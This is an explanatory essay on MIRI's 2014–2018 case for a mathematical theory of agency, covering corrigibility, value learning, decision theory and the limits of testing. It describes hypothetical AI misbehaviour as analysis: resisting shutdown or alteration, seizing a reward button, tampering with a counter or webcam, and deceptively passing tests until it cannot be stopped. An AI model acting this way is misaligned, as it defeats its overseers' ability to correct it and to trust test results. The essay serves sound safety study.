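# What MIRI's 2014–2018 case for a mathematical theory of agency claimed

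## What was MIRI working on between 2014 and 2018?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Between 2014 and 2018, its researchers argued that aligning such a system with justified confidence would require a mathematical theory of how agents should reason and decide. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its operators, or people generally, intend.

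MIRI's argument can be read as making a strong or a weak claim about experiments. On the strong reading, MIRI predicted that experiments would contribute nothing useful to alignment, and a few years of useful experiments would be enough to refute it. On the weak reading, MIRI held that alignment needed experiments but that they could not be sufficient for superhuman agents. Useful experiments on weaker systems would not refute this second claim, and might not even test it.

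In 2015 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, posted an essay called *MIRI's Approach* to the forum LessWrong. A commenter writing as jacob_cannell asked why one should not test safety "long before the system is superintelligent", for example on a population of a hundred childlike AIs. Soares endorsed another commenter's answer that such tests would help only if one could show that their results still held once the system had more resources.

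### The institute and its documents

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such an AI would be a problem, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years on foundational mathematics. In 2017 its leaders, who had begun to worry that advanced AI might come fairly soon, added a more engineering-heavy line of work. By 2020 they doubted that any of their research would succeed in time, and MIRI now campaigns for a halt to AI development.

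The group doing the mathematics was very small. In mid-2015 it had three research fellows, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015). Soares, a former Google engineer who had joined in April 2014, ran the institute and, according to MIRI's overview of its staff, was the primary author of most of the technical agenda. Jessica Taylor joined the research team in August 2015 with a master's degree in computer science from Stanford. The mathematician Andrew Critch followed in September, and Scott Garrabrant was due to join at the end of the year, after a mathematics doctorate at UCLA. The 2014 agenda cites papers on probability and logic by Abram Demski, who later became Garrabrant's co-author. The views attributed to MIRI are therefore those of a handful of people, whose writing sometimes differed.

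The main texts, in order of date:

- **December 2014.** Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out the research agenda. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced it together with six supporting papers, one for each research topic.
- **July 2015.** Soares explained the reasoning behind the agenda in plainer language in *MIRI's Approach*, which appeared first on MIRI's blog.
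- **Early 2017.** Taylor wrote up the main motivations for the largest part of the agenda, in a post that MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) passed on to its readers.
- **2017.** Springer published the agenda in an anthology, with some rewording, as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.
- **Autumn 2018.** Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* (2019), first as a series of posts and the following February as a paper. On 22 November 2018 Soares published a strategy update that described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", roughly, making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense.

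The new title of 2017 was meant to distinguish the agenda from a second one, which MIRI had announced in July 2016 that it would pursue in parallel. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for that second agenda, covering how to specify the right objectives for increasingly capable learning systems and how to prevent harm when an objective is slightly wrong. MIRI therefore did not simply ignore machine learning, but the plan is weak evidence of a lasting commitment, because MIRI dropped it when Taylor and LaVictoire left, according to the *Agent foundations* page on Issawiki, the personal wiki of the researcher Issa Rice.

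MIRI's work was also theoretical for a practical reason. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (March 2015), Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor as executive director, said that without concrete designs for human-level AI to test, research on these problems "must be theoretical and exploratory". He compared it to the study of quantum algorithms long before anyone had a large quantum computer. This reason would no longer apply once there were suitable systems to test, but the agenda also contained others that would still apply.

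### Three parts, of which one became famous

Soares and Fallenstein divided the alignment problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes, and specifying goals worth pursuing. They called work on the first challenge highly reliable agent design, or HRAD. People usually mean this work when they talk about MIRI's mathematics.

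The second part, error tolerance, starts from the observation that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off or altered, since either would make it less likely to reach the goal. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "corrigible" agents, which lack that incentive. Their toy version of the problem was to write down preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a shutdown button, without giving it a motive to press the button itself or to keep others away from it. Stuart Armstrong had a partial solution, which made the agent indifferent to the button, but Soares and Fallenstein did not think it fully satisfactory.

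The third part (value learning in the 2014 text, value specification in the later one) concerns what the agent should want. Nobody can write out everything an operator intends, so the agent has to learn it, and the learning can go wrong in ways the training examples do not reveal. Suppose someone labels many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering people "bad". The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and an agent that learned this rule might build smiling animatronic dolls. Even an agent that could work out what its makers meant might still not do it, just as people use contraceptives although they understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

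HRAD supplied four of the agenda's six research topics. Soares and Fallenstein said it took up this much of the agenda because it gave rise to "the largest number of currently tractable research questions". That reason reflects where they thought mathematicians could make a start more than where they thought most of the danger lay. They also said explicitly that a reliable agent with the wrong goals would do no good. "Agent foundations" was MIRI's name for the whole agenda, but, as Issawiki notes, some people seem to use it for HRAD alone. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call HRAD "one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches" to AI safety. Objections to HRAD may not apply to other parts of the agenda, such as the work on shutdown buttons.

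### The idealised agents MIRI started from

HRAD built on three earlier theories that described perfect learning or perfect action for a machine with unlimited computing power. MIRI's researchers used these theories both as a model for their own work and as a contrast to it.

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction in effect turns Occam's razor into a formula for prediction. A predictor receives a sequence of bits, one per turn, and must forecast the next. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the sequence. Each program's starting weight halves for every extra bit of its length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The predictor discards programs that disagree with the bits it has seen and combines the forecasts of the rest according to their weights.

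Marcus Hutter added action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, sends an output to its environment on every turn and receives an observation and a reward in return. It weighs programs much as Solomonoff's predictor does, works out what each surviving program implies about future rewards, and picks the action that leads to the highest expected total. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this in 2007 into a measure of intelligence:

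Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ ranges over computable environments, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, and simpler environments count more. AIXI gets the top score more or less by definition.

Nobody can run AIXI, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs. It is an unbounded solution, a method that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein admired this kind of result and said that the Legg–Hutter measure was the type of formalisation they were looking for, but they objected that it answered the wrong question in two respects.

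One difference between AIXI and a real machine is that AIXI sits outside its environment and exchanges signals with it through a channel. Nothing in the environment can damage AIXI, copy it or read its code. Soares remarked in the LessWrong discussion that AIXI is also large enough to contain every environment it considers. A real machine is a small part of the world it is trying to model.

The other is the reward. The measure scores an agent on what comes in through its channel, regardless of what happens outside it. Soares and Fallenstein expected very high-scoring agents to find ways to seize the channel. For example, if an operator rewards good work by pressing a button, taking over the button may be the most reliable way to score highly. They thought punishing such attempts would not help much, because a capable agent would then have a reason to placate its programmers until it no longer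 needed to.

### Four open problems

The four HRAD topics are mostly attempts to say what should replace these idealisations once the agent is no longer treated as separate from its environment. The topics overlap, as MIRI noted in its agenda.

*Realistic world-models.* A robot might have to model the building that contains its own processor. Solomonoff's predictor could take any program as a hypothesis about the building. The robot should consider only worlds that contain a machine running its own algorithm, but Soares and Fallenstein did not know how to define that set, or what "simplest" should mean within it. They called this the problem of naturalized induction. A related problem is how to connect the robot's goals to its model of the world. If its task is to make diamond, and it describes diamond in terms of carbon atoms, it must be able to identify carbon atoms in its model, and to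 identify them again after it replaces the atomic model with a quantum-mechanical one.

Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant built *Embedded Agency* around the same problem. They described an agent that must fit its models of the world inside that world, and must reason about itself as a physical object made of parts that may work against each other. They grouped the open questions into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Most of these are the 2014 problems regrouped, but subsystem alignment, which covers conflict between an agent's parts, had no heading of its own in the 2014 agenda.

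*Decision theory.* Two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that reasons about cause and effect treats its opponent's move as fixed, because nothing it does can physically influence that move. Defecting then earns one more point whichever move the opponent makes, so the program defects. Its copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. But because identical programs make identical moves, each program could only have got 2 points by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

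The natural repair is to assume that if this program cooperated, all its copies would too, but that requires defining a copy. Soares and Fallenstein asked whether the same algorithm in another programming language would count, and whether an opponent that matches the program's behaviour only 98% of the time would. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* explains that earlier researchers had shown that programs able to read each other's strategies could cooperate, but only if they were exact duplicates. Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Fallenstein, LaVictoire and Yudkowsky, removed that restriction in 2014 with programs that look for a proof of what the opponent will do. A program that cooperates whenever it can prove its opponent will cooperate will do so with differently written programs of the same kind, and a defector cannot exploit it.

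In the agenda, MIRI's researchers worried that a smarter-than-human system built using ordinary causal reasoning might act badly in systematic ways, even with good goals. They thought such reasoning was probably good enough to build the system, and did not claim that machines need a better decision theory to become powerful.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, a ball dropped into a box containing an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine may come out of either of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory to bet on where the ball will emerge. Someone who has the complete blueprint may still have to guess, because the machine may be too complicated to trace through. Standard probability theory does not allow for this second kind of uncertainty,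 because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Any agent that predicts the effect of a plan or the behaviour of a piece of software faces logical uncertainty nearly all the time.

To work out what rules the guessing should follow, MIRI's researchers studied a restricted version in which a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, which can express the claim that the ball will come out of one particular chute and not the other. Even choosing the starting probabilities was hard. Hutter and colleagues had defined a set with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computation could even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that nobody yet knew which properties the starting probabilities should have, or which properties were possible together.

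*Vingean reflection* is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict the behaviour of something smarter than oneself. Suppose an AI system is about to build a more intelligent successor and wants to be sure that the successor is safe. It cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It therefore has to trust the successor on general grounds. Soares and Fallenstein thought a cautious agent might want something close to mathematical proof before building the successor, but relying on proof runs into an obstacle from logic.

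Say the successor takes an action only when it has proved the action safe. The parent then needs the principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the parent is asking that system to certify itself. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later showed something sharper: if such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it already proves P. A system that contained this principle for every P would therefore prove every sentence, "0 = 1" among them. The parent can safely vouch for a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation has to reason with less power than the one before, which is an odd way to improve. (The cooperating programs in the prisoner's dilemma owe their success to the same theorem. There it helps.)

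Of the four problems, this one looks most like an artefact of the chosen formalism, since practical machines are unlikely to do most of their thinking by formal proof. Soares and Fallenstein raised this worry themselves and answered that many of the same obstacles had already appeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic, and that a few results carried over to logical uncertainty. At the end of 2014 they had partial solutions in toy models.

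## Why did MIRI think testing could not be enough?

MIRI's case for working on these problems began with testing. Soares and Fallenstein thought that no amount of it could by itself justify deploying a smarter-than-human system, and they gave their reasons in about a page at the start of the agenda's section on HRAD. They did not number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A powerful search process finds solutions that its designers did not foresee.
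2. Tests cover only those features of the world that the designers thought relevant.
3. A smarter-than-human agent will meet situations, and come up with plans, that no test contained.
4. Some of its mistakes could be catastrophic, and nobody could reverse them.
5. So passing tests does not justify deploying the agent unless people also understand why it works.

A search process here is any procedure that tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score best. Examples include an agent choosing between plans and an evolutionary algorithm, which imitates natural selection. The agenda's evidence that search processes produce surprising results was a single experiment with an evolutionary algorithm.

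### The oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to build into chips, so Layzell wanted a circuit without any and supplied only ten transistors. The transistors plugged into a purpose-built "evolvable motherboard", whose programmable switches could connect them in any combination. A genetic algorithm proposed wiring patterns, the board turned each into a real circuit, and the algorithm bred new patterns from those that scored best.

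At first Layzell rewarded only oscillation. This failed because transistors wired together at random hardly ever oscillate, so he began rewarding any strong output, even noise. Ten of twenty runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some circuits scored well without being oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seemed to be amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds while the equipment took its samples. The printed tracks on the board served as the aerial.

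This could not have happened on a simulated board unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves, because a simulated circuit is affected only by the influences its programmers include. Soares pointed out in *MIRI's Approach* that designers who tested their algorithm only on such a board, however extensively, would have had no warning of the problem.

The experiment differs a little from MIRI's retelling. Soares wrote in 2015 that the algorithm had "entirely avoided using the built-in capacitors", but there were no built-in capacitors. The radio circuits also benefited from a reward that Layzell had added on purpose, so the surprise came partly from a badly chosen score. A further test, with the oscilloscope, exposed them. The experiment shows that one test can miss what another catches, but MIRI needed to show more than that.

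Two other findings in the same paper fit MIRI's argument better. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had extensively filtered its power supply. They worked again when reloaded, with the iron on or off, provided the board set its switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when he disconnected it. All these circuits had passed their tests, but they depended on conditions that nobody had known were part of the test.

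These cases also show that the second step of the argument is too strong as stated. It holds for simulations, but a test on real hardware includes many things the designers never thought about, such as the soldering iron. The designers cannot tell which of these things the result depends on, so they cannot tell when the result will stop holding.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an AI system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^3000. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 0.1% of the time. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients has a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its frequency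 is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that researchers still cannot conclude from zero cases that the drug does not cause the side effect.

A limit of 0.1% may be far too high. A system that fails once in a thousand decisions will fail about ten times in 10,000. That is tolerable for most software, because its makers can fix faults found in use, but not for a system where one failure could be irreversible. Operators who wanted at most a 1% chance of any failure in 10,000 decisions would need a failure rate of about one in a million, and establishing that rate would take about three million tests without a failure.

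The calculation also assumes that the situations in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Say that 5% of them are of a kind that no test contained. The tests limit the failure rate in the familiar 95% of situations, but in the rest it could be anything up to 100%. The highest overall rate compatible with the results is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%,

about fifty times the original limit. More tests of the old kind would hardly help, since even a billion of them would leave the limit at 5%. If every situation in use is new, the limit is 100% and the tests have established nothing.

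Better statistics can relax some of these assumptions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing that controls the risk of stopping while new failures are still too likely. The rule can account for differences between testing and use, but only if the testers know what those differences are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists what any inference from tests to deployment requires: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and grounds for thinking that the system is safe and has not merely learned to pass the tests. Running more tests of the same kind only increases the sample size.

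### Why use would differ from testing

In Arbital's *Context disaster*, an undated article that uses January 2017 in one of its examples, Yudkowsky wrote that random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel but none about draws from a different one. Taken alone, this would be an objection to every prediction. Physicists have measured the mass of the electron only in the past, and they do not worry that it will change next year. Yudkowsky accepted that he needed specific reasons to think that a weak AI and a stronger version of it are like different barrels.

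One reason is that a stronger system has more options. Suppose an AI's goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by performing its tasks well, which pleases its programmers. Once it is more capable, the same goal could lead it to give people heroin, because that would produce more smiles.

The other main reason is deception, since a capable AI with the wrong goals may placate its programmers until they can no longer stop it. This undermines testing much more than a change of circumstances does. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives a simple example in which an AI is as likely as not to be misaligned, and a misaligned AI would misbehave on a random 1% of tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that it is misaligned is below 1 in 20,000. But this calculation treats the AI's strategy as fixed. If a misaligned AI can recognise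 tests and behaves well in all of them, it passes exactly as often as an aligned one, and the probability that it is misaligned stays at one half however many tests it passes.

John Danaher, a law lecturer in Galway, thought this reasoning had "some pretty profound epistemic costs", because it seemed that no amount of evidence could rule out such a betrayal. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compared people who reason this way to believers who say that God may have reasons for permitting evil that humans cannot see. His main target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but Yudkowsky replied on Arbital with an analogy. If someone promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you, asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday cannot reassure you, because a con man would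 hand them over too. "You will simply have to get your evidence from somewhere else," Yudkowsky wrote, and he suggested recording the AI's thoughts from before it could have learned to hide them.

He limited the argument to outward behaviour. This answers Danaher's charge that nothing could count as evidence, but it also means the argument might not apply to methods that observe what happens inside the system.

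Yudkowsky did not think the barrel analogy settled the matter. If two barrels are similar, draws from one can tell you something about the other. He asked how shocked people should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if an AI that behaved well while weak behaved badly once it was stronger, and said that people who expect alignment to be hard would answer about 1. Someone who expects AI to improve in small steps, with thorough tests at each, could reasonably give a higher number, because each version would resemble the last. Small steps are less reassuring about deception, unless testers catch an early, clumsy attempt.

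### Two things to understand

MIRI's approach included testing, which Soares called essential. But in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein rejected relying on tests combined with "a gut-level intuition" that the system would keep working elsewhere. They also wanted a formal understanding, which they defined as knowing "precisely what problem the system is intended to solve" and "precisely why this practical system is expected to solve that abstract problem".

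Layzell's circuits show how either part can be missing. He wanted a stable oscillator, but a radio receiver could earn a high score, so the score was not a correct statement of the problem. In the soldering iron case, the circuits did oscillate, but nobody knew why. Bird and Layzell admitted that even the successful circuits were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. When they simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, the circuits did not oscillate.

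HRAD, with its questions about what good reasoning and good decisions are, was mostly an attempt at the first part. Soares and Fallenstein said the second part "must wait for the development of practical smarter-than-human systems". So even if the agenda had succeeded completely, it would have supplied only half of the understanding needed for their argument. The other half would have to come from studying a real machine, presumably with experiments, so somebody would have to build that machine before anyone could finish the argument for its safety.

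### Does understanding require a theory of agency?

If the premises are right, people need some understanding beyond test results, but the premises don't imply that this understanding must be a mathematical theory of how agents reason and decide. To reach that conclusion, MIRI also needed the premise that nobody can understand a general-purpose reasoner well enough to trust it without a formal account of good reasoning and good decisions.

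Soares and Fallenstein defended something like this near the end of the agenda. They wrote in 2014 that people who had to evaluate practical methods before formalising the problems those methods should solve would be "forced to rely on unreliable intuition". In the 2017 version, they softened this to "our intuitions". Soares gave the example of probability theory. Researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without it, but they could not have formulated the assumption that data are "independent and identically distributed". The limit of 0.1% depends on this assumption, and a tester who lacked the concept would not know when 3,000 clean results had stopped being informative.

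A recent result gives the premise some support. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent's behaviour follows from an internal model of its world, and derives limits on what the agent could do in environments where nobody has observed it. Without some assumption, observations in one environment put no limits on behaviour in another. This mathematical description of agents provides part of what MIRI had in mind, although somebody still has to show that a given system fits it.

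But the agenda's choice between gut feeling and formal understanding leaves out much of what engineers rely on. They may know a mechanism in detail without a general theory of it, and researchers might gain such knowledge of an AI by examining its internals. Engineers can also restrict a system to conditions like those in which they tested it, though this makes it somewhat less useful. Even if the understanding has to be mathematical, it could come from a theory of learning that explains when a trained network's good behaviour carries over to new inputs. Soares acknowledged in 2015 that many researchers were already working on theoretical foundations for deep learning. MIRI preferred problems whose solutions would be useful whatever the design of the eventual machine, which is a reason to choose a theory of agency but does not show that one is necessary.

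The evolved radio can support either side. Bird and Layzell worked out what the circuit was doing by probing it, without any theory of what genetic algorithms produce. For example, they noticed that the output voltage of many non-oscillating circuits rose when a hand came near, which confirmed that the inputs had the very high impedance a receiver would need. But they could draw on the whole of electronics, and Soares believed that for AI "similarly large chunks" of the necessary theory were still missing. Whether he was right depends on how much an idealised account of reasoning can explain about a real machine, not on the limits of testing.

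## Why would solving an idealised problem help with a real machine?

MIRI found its research problems by asking what it still could not do if the task were much simpler. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares gave the examples of having unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. If nobody can say how to build a safe AI even with both, faster computers alone will not solve the problem.

The question raises more problems than a small institute can work on, so MIRI chose those that mathematicians could already make progress on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve anyway, and that were too risky to leave to an AI system. For example, Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because many researchers were already studying it. They thought a capable AI system could take over work on computer vision, but not on the problem of its own incentive to deceive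 its programmers.

Soares thought few people would object to the filters. He expected more people to dispute the claim that solutions to such simplified problems would make real software safer, whatever its design. His main argument for that claim came from chess.

### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside it. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows from the one before. But in chess, after a few moves "no step is certain" (text from ExplorePAHistory), because the opponent's choices would keep interrupting the machine's sequence of steps.

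Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess shows that a machine can consider every move its opponent might make, so it doesn't have to predict which one the opponent will choose. Poe had missed this. The possible games form a tree that branches at every move, and the tree is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss and then works backwards. On its own turn, it gives a position the value of the best position it can move to, and on the opponent's turn, the value of the worst position for the machine that the opponent can move to. When it gets back to the current position, it has found a perfect move.

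This is an unbounded solution. Shannon put the number of possible games at around 10^120, so no real computer could finish the search. In the same paper he described programs that look only some moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions are, for instance by counting pieces. *Unbounded analysis*, an undated article on Arbital, says later programmers needed several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice. For example, if a program has a move that guarantees a draw and finds that another move lets the opponent win, it need not examine the opponent's other replies to that move. Soares counted 46 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov. The Arbital article counts 47, to the 1997 match.

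MIRI concluded that the concepts carry over to practice even though the algorithm does not. Deep Blue searched a game tree, though it never computed the full one. The full search also defines "best play", and counting pieces is useful because it gives a rough estimate of how the game would end with best play. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without these ideas. Soares added that DeepMind's founders had named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which set out a theory of ideal reward-seeking agents, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

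But chess was an unusually favourable case, because its rules define exactly what counts as winning. MIRI's researchers were still looking for an equally exact definition of success in their own problem.

*Unbounded analysis* also states the principle behind the argument, that someone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power "definitely can't solve it using bounded computing power". This is true almost by definition, since a program that works on a real computer would also work on an infinite one. But it does not follow that the theory has to come first. Engineers might train a neural network that does the task well without knowing how the network works. Their training procedure would still be a solution for both kinds of computer. They would still have to show that the network was reliable, so MIRI's conclusion follows only if the principle is combined with MIRI's argument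 about the limits of testing.

### Ten diamonds or a thousand

Soares's example of a simplified problem was how to program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the machine may take anything apart to get the carbon. Soares said that nobody knew how to write such a program.

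Researchers knew how to solve some other problems by brute force. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A program with enough computing power, in effect a limited version of AIXI, could learn which answers score best. The same method would work if the questions were about conversations.

Soares divided AI's open problems into those that people could solve in principle but not in practice, and those that they could not yet solve even in principle. In 2015, vision and language belonged to the first group. He thought that most AI research, including deep learning, addressed problems in this group, and that they mattered more for making AI capable than for aligning it. MIRI chose to work on the second group, which included the diamond problem.

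The box has to be indestructible because of how the program chooses its actions. As an illustration, give a diamond-making agent a counter that is supposed to show how many diamonds exist, and let it choose between two actions:

| Action | Diamonds made | Counter reads |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper with the counter | 0 | 1,000 |

If the agent's score is the reading on the counter, it compares 10 with 1,000 and tampers. It may do this knowing that there are no diamonds. Making the counter harder to tamper with may not stop it. If tampering succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the counter at zero, the expected reading is 1,000q, which is more than 10 whenever q is above 1%. A camera has the same weakness. The undated Arbital article *Ontology identification* explains that an agent that wants to see pictures of diamonds could build a device that takes over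 its webcam and shows it such pictures.

An agent scored on the diamonds themselves would compare 10 with 0 and run the factory. Soares had discussed scoring of this kind in a technical report that MIRI (2015) released in January of that year, and the agenda relied on it. The difficulty is in writing down the score. The two agents choose the action *a* that maximises, respectively,

Σ_h w(h) · R(h, a)  and  Σ_h w(h) · D(h, a).

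Here h is a hypothesis about the world and w(h) is its weight. R(h, *a*) is the counter reading that h predicts after action *a*, and D(h, *a*) is the number of diamonds that would exist after that action if h were true. R is easy to obtain because each hypothesis is a program that outputs a prediction of what the agent will observe. But there is no general way to compute D. A program that predicts the camera images very well may contain a detailed model of atoms, but nobody has specified that model's format or knows where to look for the carbon.

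One could try to fix the format of the hypotheses in advance. *Ontology identification* discusses hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclear physics. They allow only hypotheses that describe a universe of classical atoms, in which each atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so a short program can compute the score by counting the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

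This works until the agent sees experiments that reveal the structure of the nucleus. A human chemist would decide that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus, and would go on wanting diamonds. The agent cannot do this, because every hypothesis it can consider describes a universe of classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis that fits the new results is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains this imaginary computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do to the real carbon around it.

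Nobody had a formula for the chemist's step, which the article calls "utility rebinding". Even with one, someone would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. Asking the programmers would help only if the agent could still identify them, and it may have learned to recognise them as things made of carbon atoms. According to the article, the problem would probably also appear well before an AI discovered new physics, because even an agent that only found a more efficient way to represent diamonds would have to locate them again.

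Soares hoped for an agent that models the world at several levels and keeps its goal as it adds new ones. People do this when they think about rocks first and atoms later. *Ontology identification* suggests restricting hypotheses to causal models, in which "the cause of a picture of a diamond" has a meaning. That would at least let the agent's goal refer to something beyond the picture, but the simplest causal model might itself be a simulation of some other program.

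### Would real machines resemble the ideal?

In the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's Approach*, Kaj Sotala objected that assuming unlimited computing power could lead researchers to focus on the wrong problems. An agent like AIXI can replace its whole picture of the world with one derived from physics, so it makes sense to ask what happens when the new picture no longer includes carbon. A real system, he argued, would never have enough computing power to do this. It would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision justified the extra computation. It would build those detailed models to serve goals it had already stated at a higher level.

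Sotala thought someone would still have to ensure that the right arrangement of particles in one model corresponded to "carbon" in another. But he expected any general AI to need a solution, and he thought experimental work in machine learning was the best way to find it. If he was right, the problem would fail MIRI's own test, which was that ordinary AI research would not solve it.

Critics had already made a broader objection that spring, after MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced a forum for the agenda's technical problems. One argued that practical AI was a collection of special-purpose techniques that looked nothing like AIXI, and that the first superintelligence would probably be a mixture of them. On this view, the theory of AIXI was simple, so everything difficult about intelligence was in the practical details it left out. Proofs about unbounded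 agents might therefore have no bearing on a real machine.

A researcher who was working for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI gave two answers. The first was that the pure theory of a *safe* agent was not at all simple, and that making it simple would be real progress. The second was that a safe design could treat prediction as a component, much as programmers use code without knowing how it works inside. Researchers could first design the agent around Solomonoff's ideal predictor, then ask whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace it.

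The second answer depends on what "well enough" means. Suppose an agent compares a million plans and its predictor judges 99% of them accurately. That leaves 10,000 misjudged plans, and if the predictor greatly overrates even a few of these, they will tend to score highest. Searching for the highest score therefore favours plans that the predictor has overrated. A proof that the design is safe with a perfect predictor would not rule this out, and neither would good average accuracy.

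The ideal models are more convincing as warnings. Another participant in the discussion pointed to 2011 work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take direct control of their own inputs. The argument shows that a more powerful computer would not fix this fault, because the agent tampers with its inputs even when its predictions are perfect. It does not require anyone to build AIXI. *Unbounded analysis* likewise credits Hutter's proposal with making it possible, for the first time, to describe a misaligned agent with complete precision.

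The same article describes the dangers of this way of working. Nobody can run the programs, so some mistakes go unnoticed. Researchers may also simplify away the thing that confused them. For instance, a parent that could simulate its successor exactly could easily decide whether to trust it, but that assumption removes the whole difficulty of Vingean reflection. The article recommends being suspicious when a paper is too easy to write. That is sensible, but it leaves the people who chose an idealisation to judge whether it has kept the important part of the problem.

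Jacob_cannell, whose suggestion of testing childlike AIs Soares had turned down, thought the demand for theory reflected an older kind of computer science. He compared modern AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations, each suited to a particular situation, and judge new techniques by trying them. Soares replied that he did not expect exact solutions. He argued that builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the world was too messy for anything except special rules, and they would have been wrong. Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Soares thought AI still lacked tools of that importance.

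Jacob_cannell answered that graphical models had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. He said that in vision, speech and most other areas, the improvised systems had survived for decades until neural networks began to replace them. If he is right, Soares's example shows that a theory can improve practice, but neural networks brought the larger change, even though their users understood the results less well.

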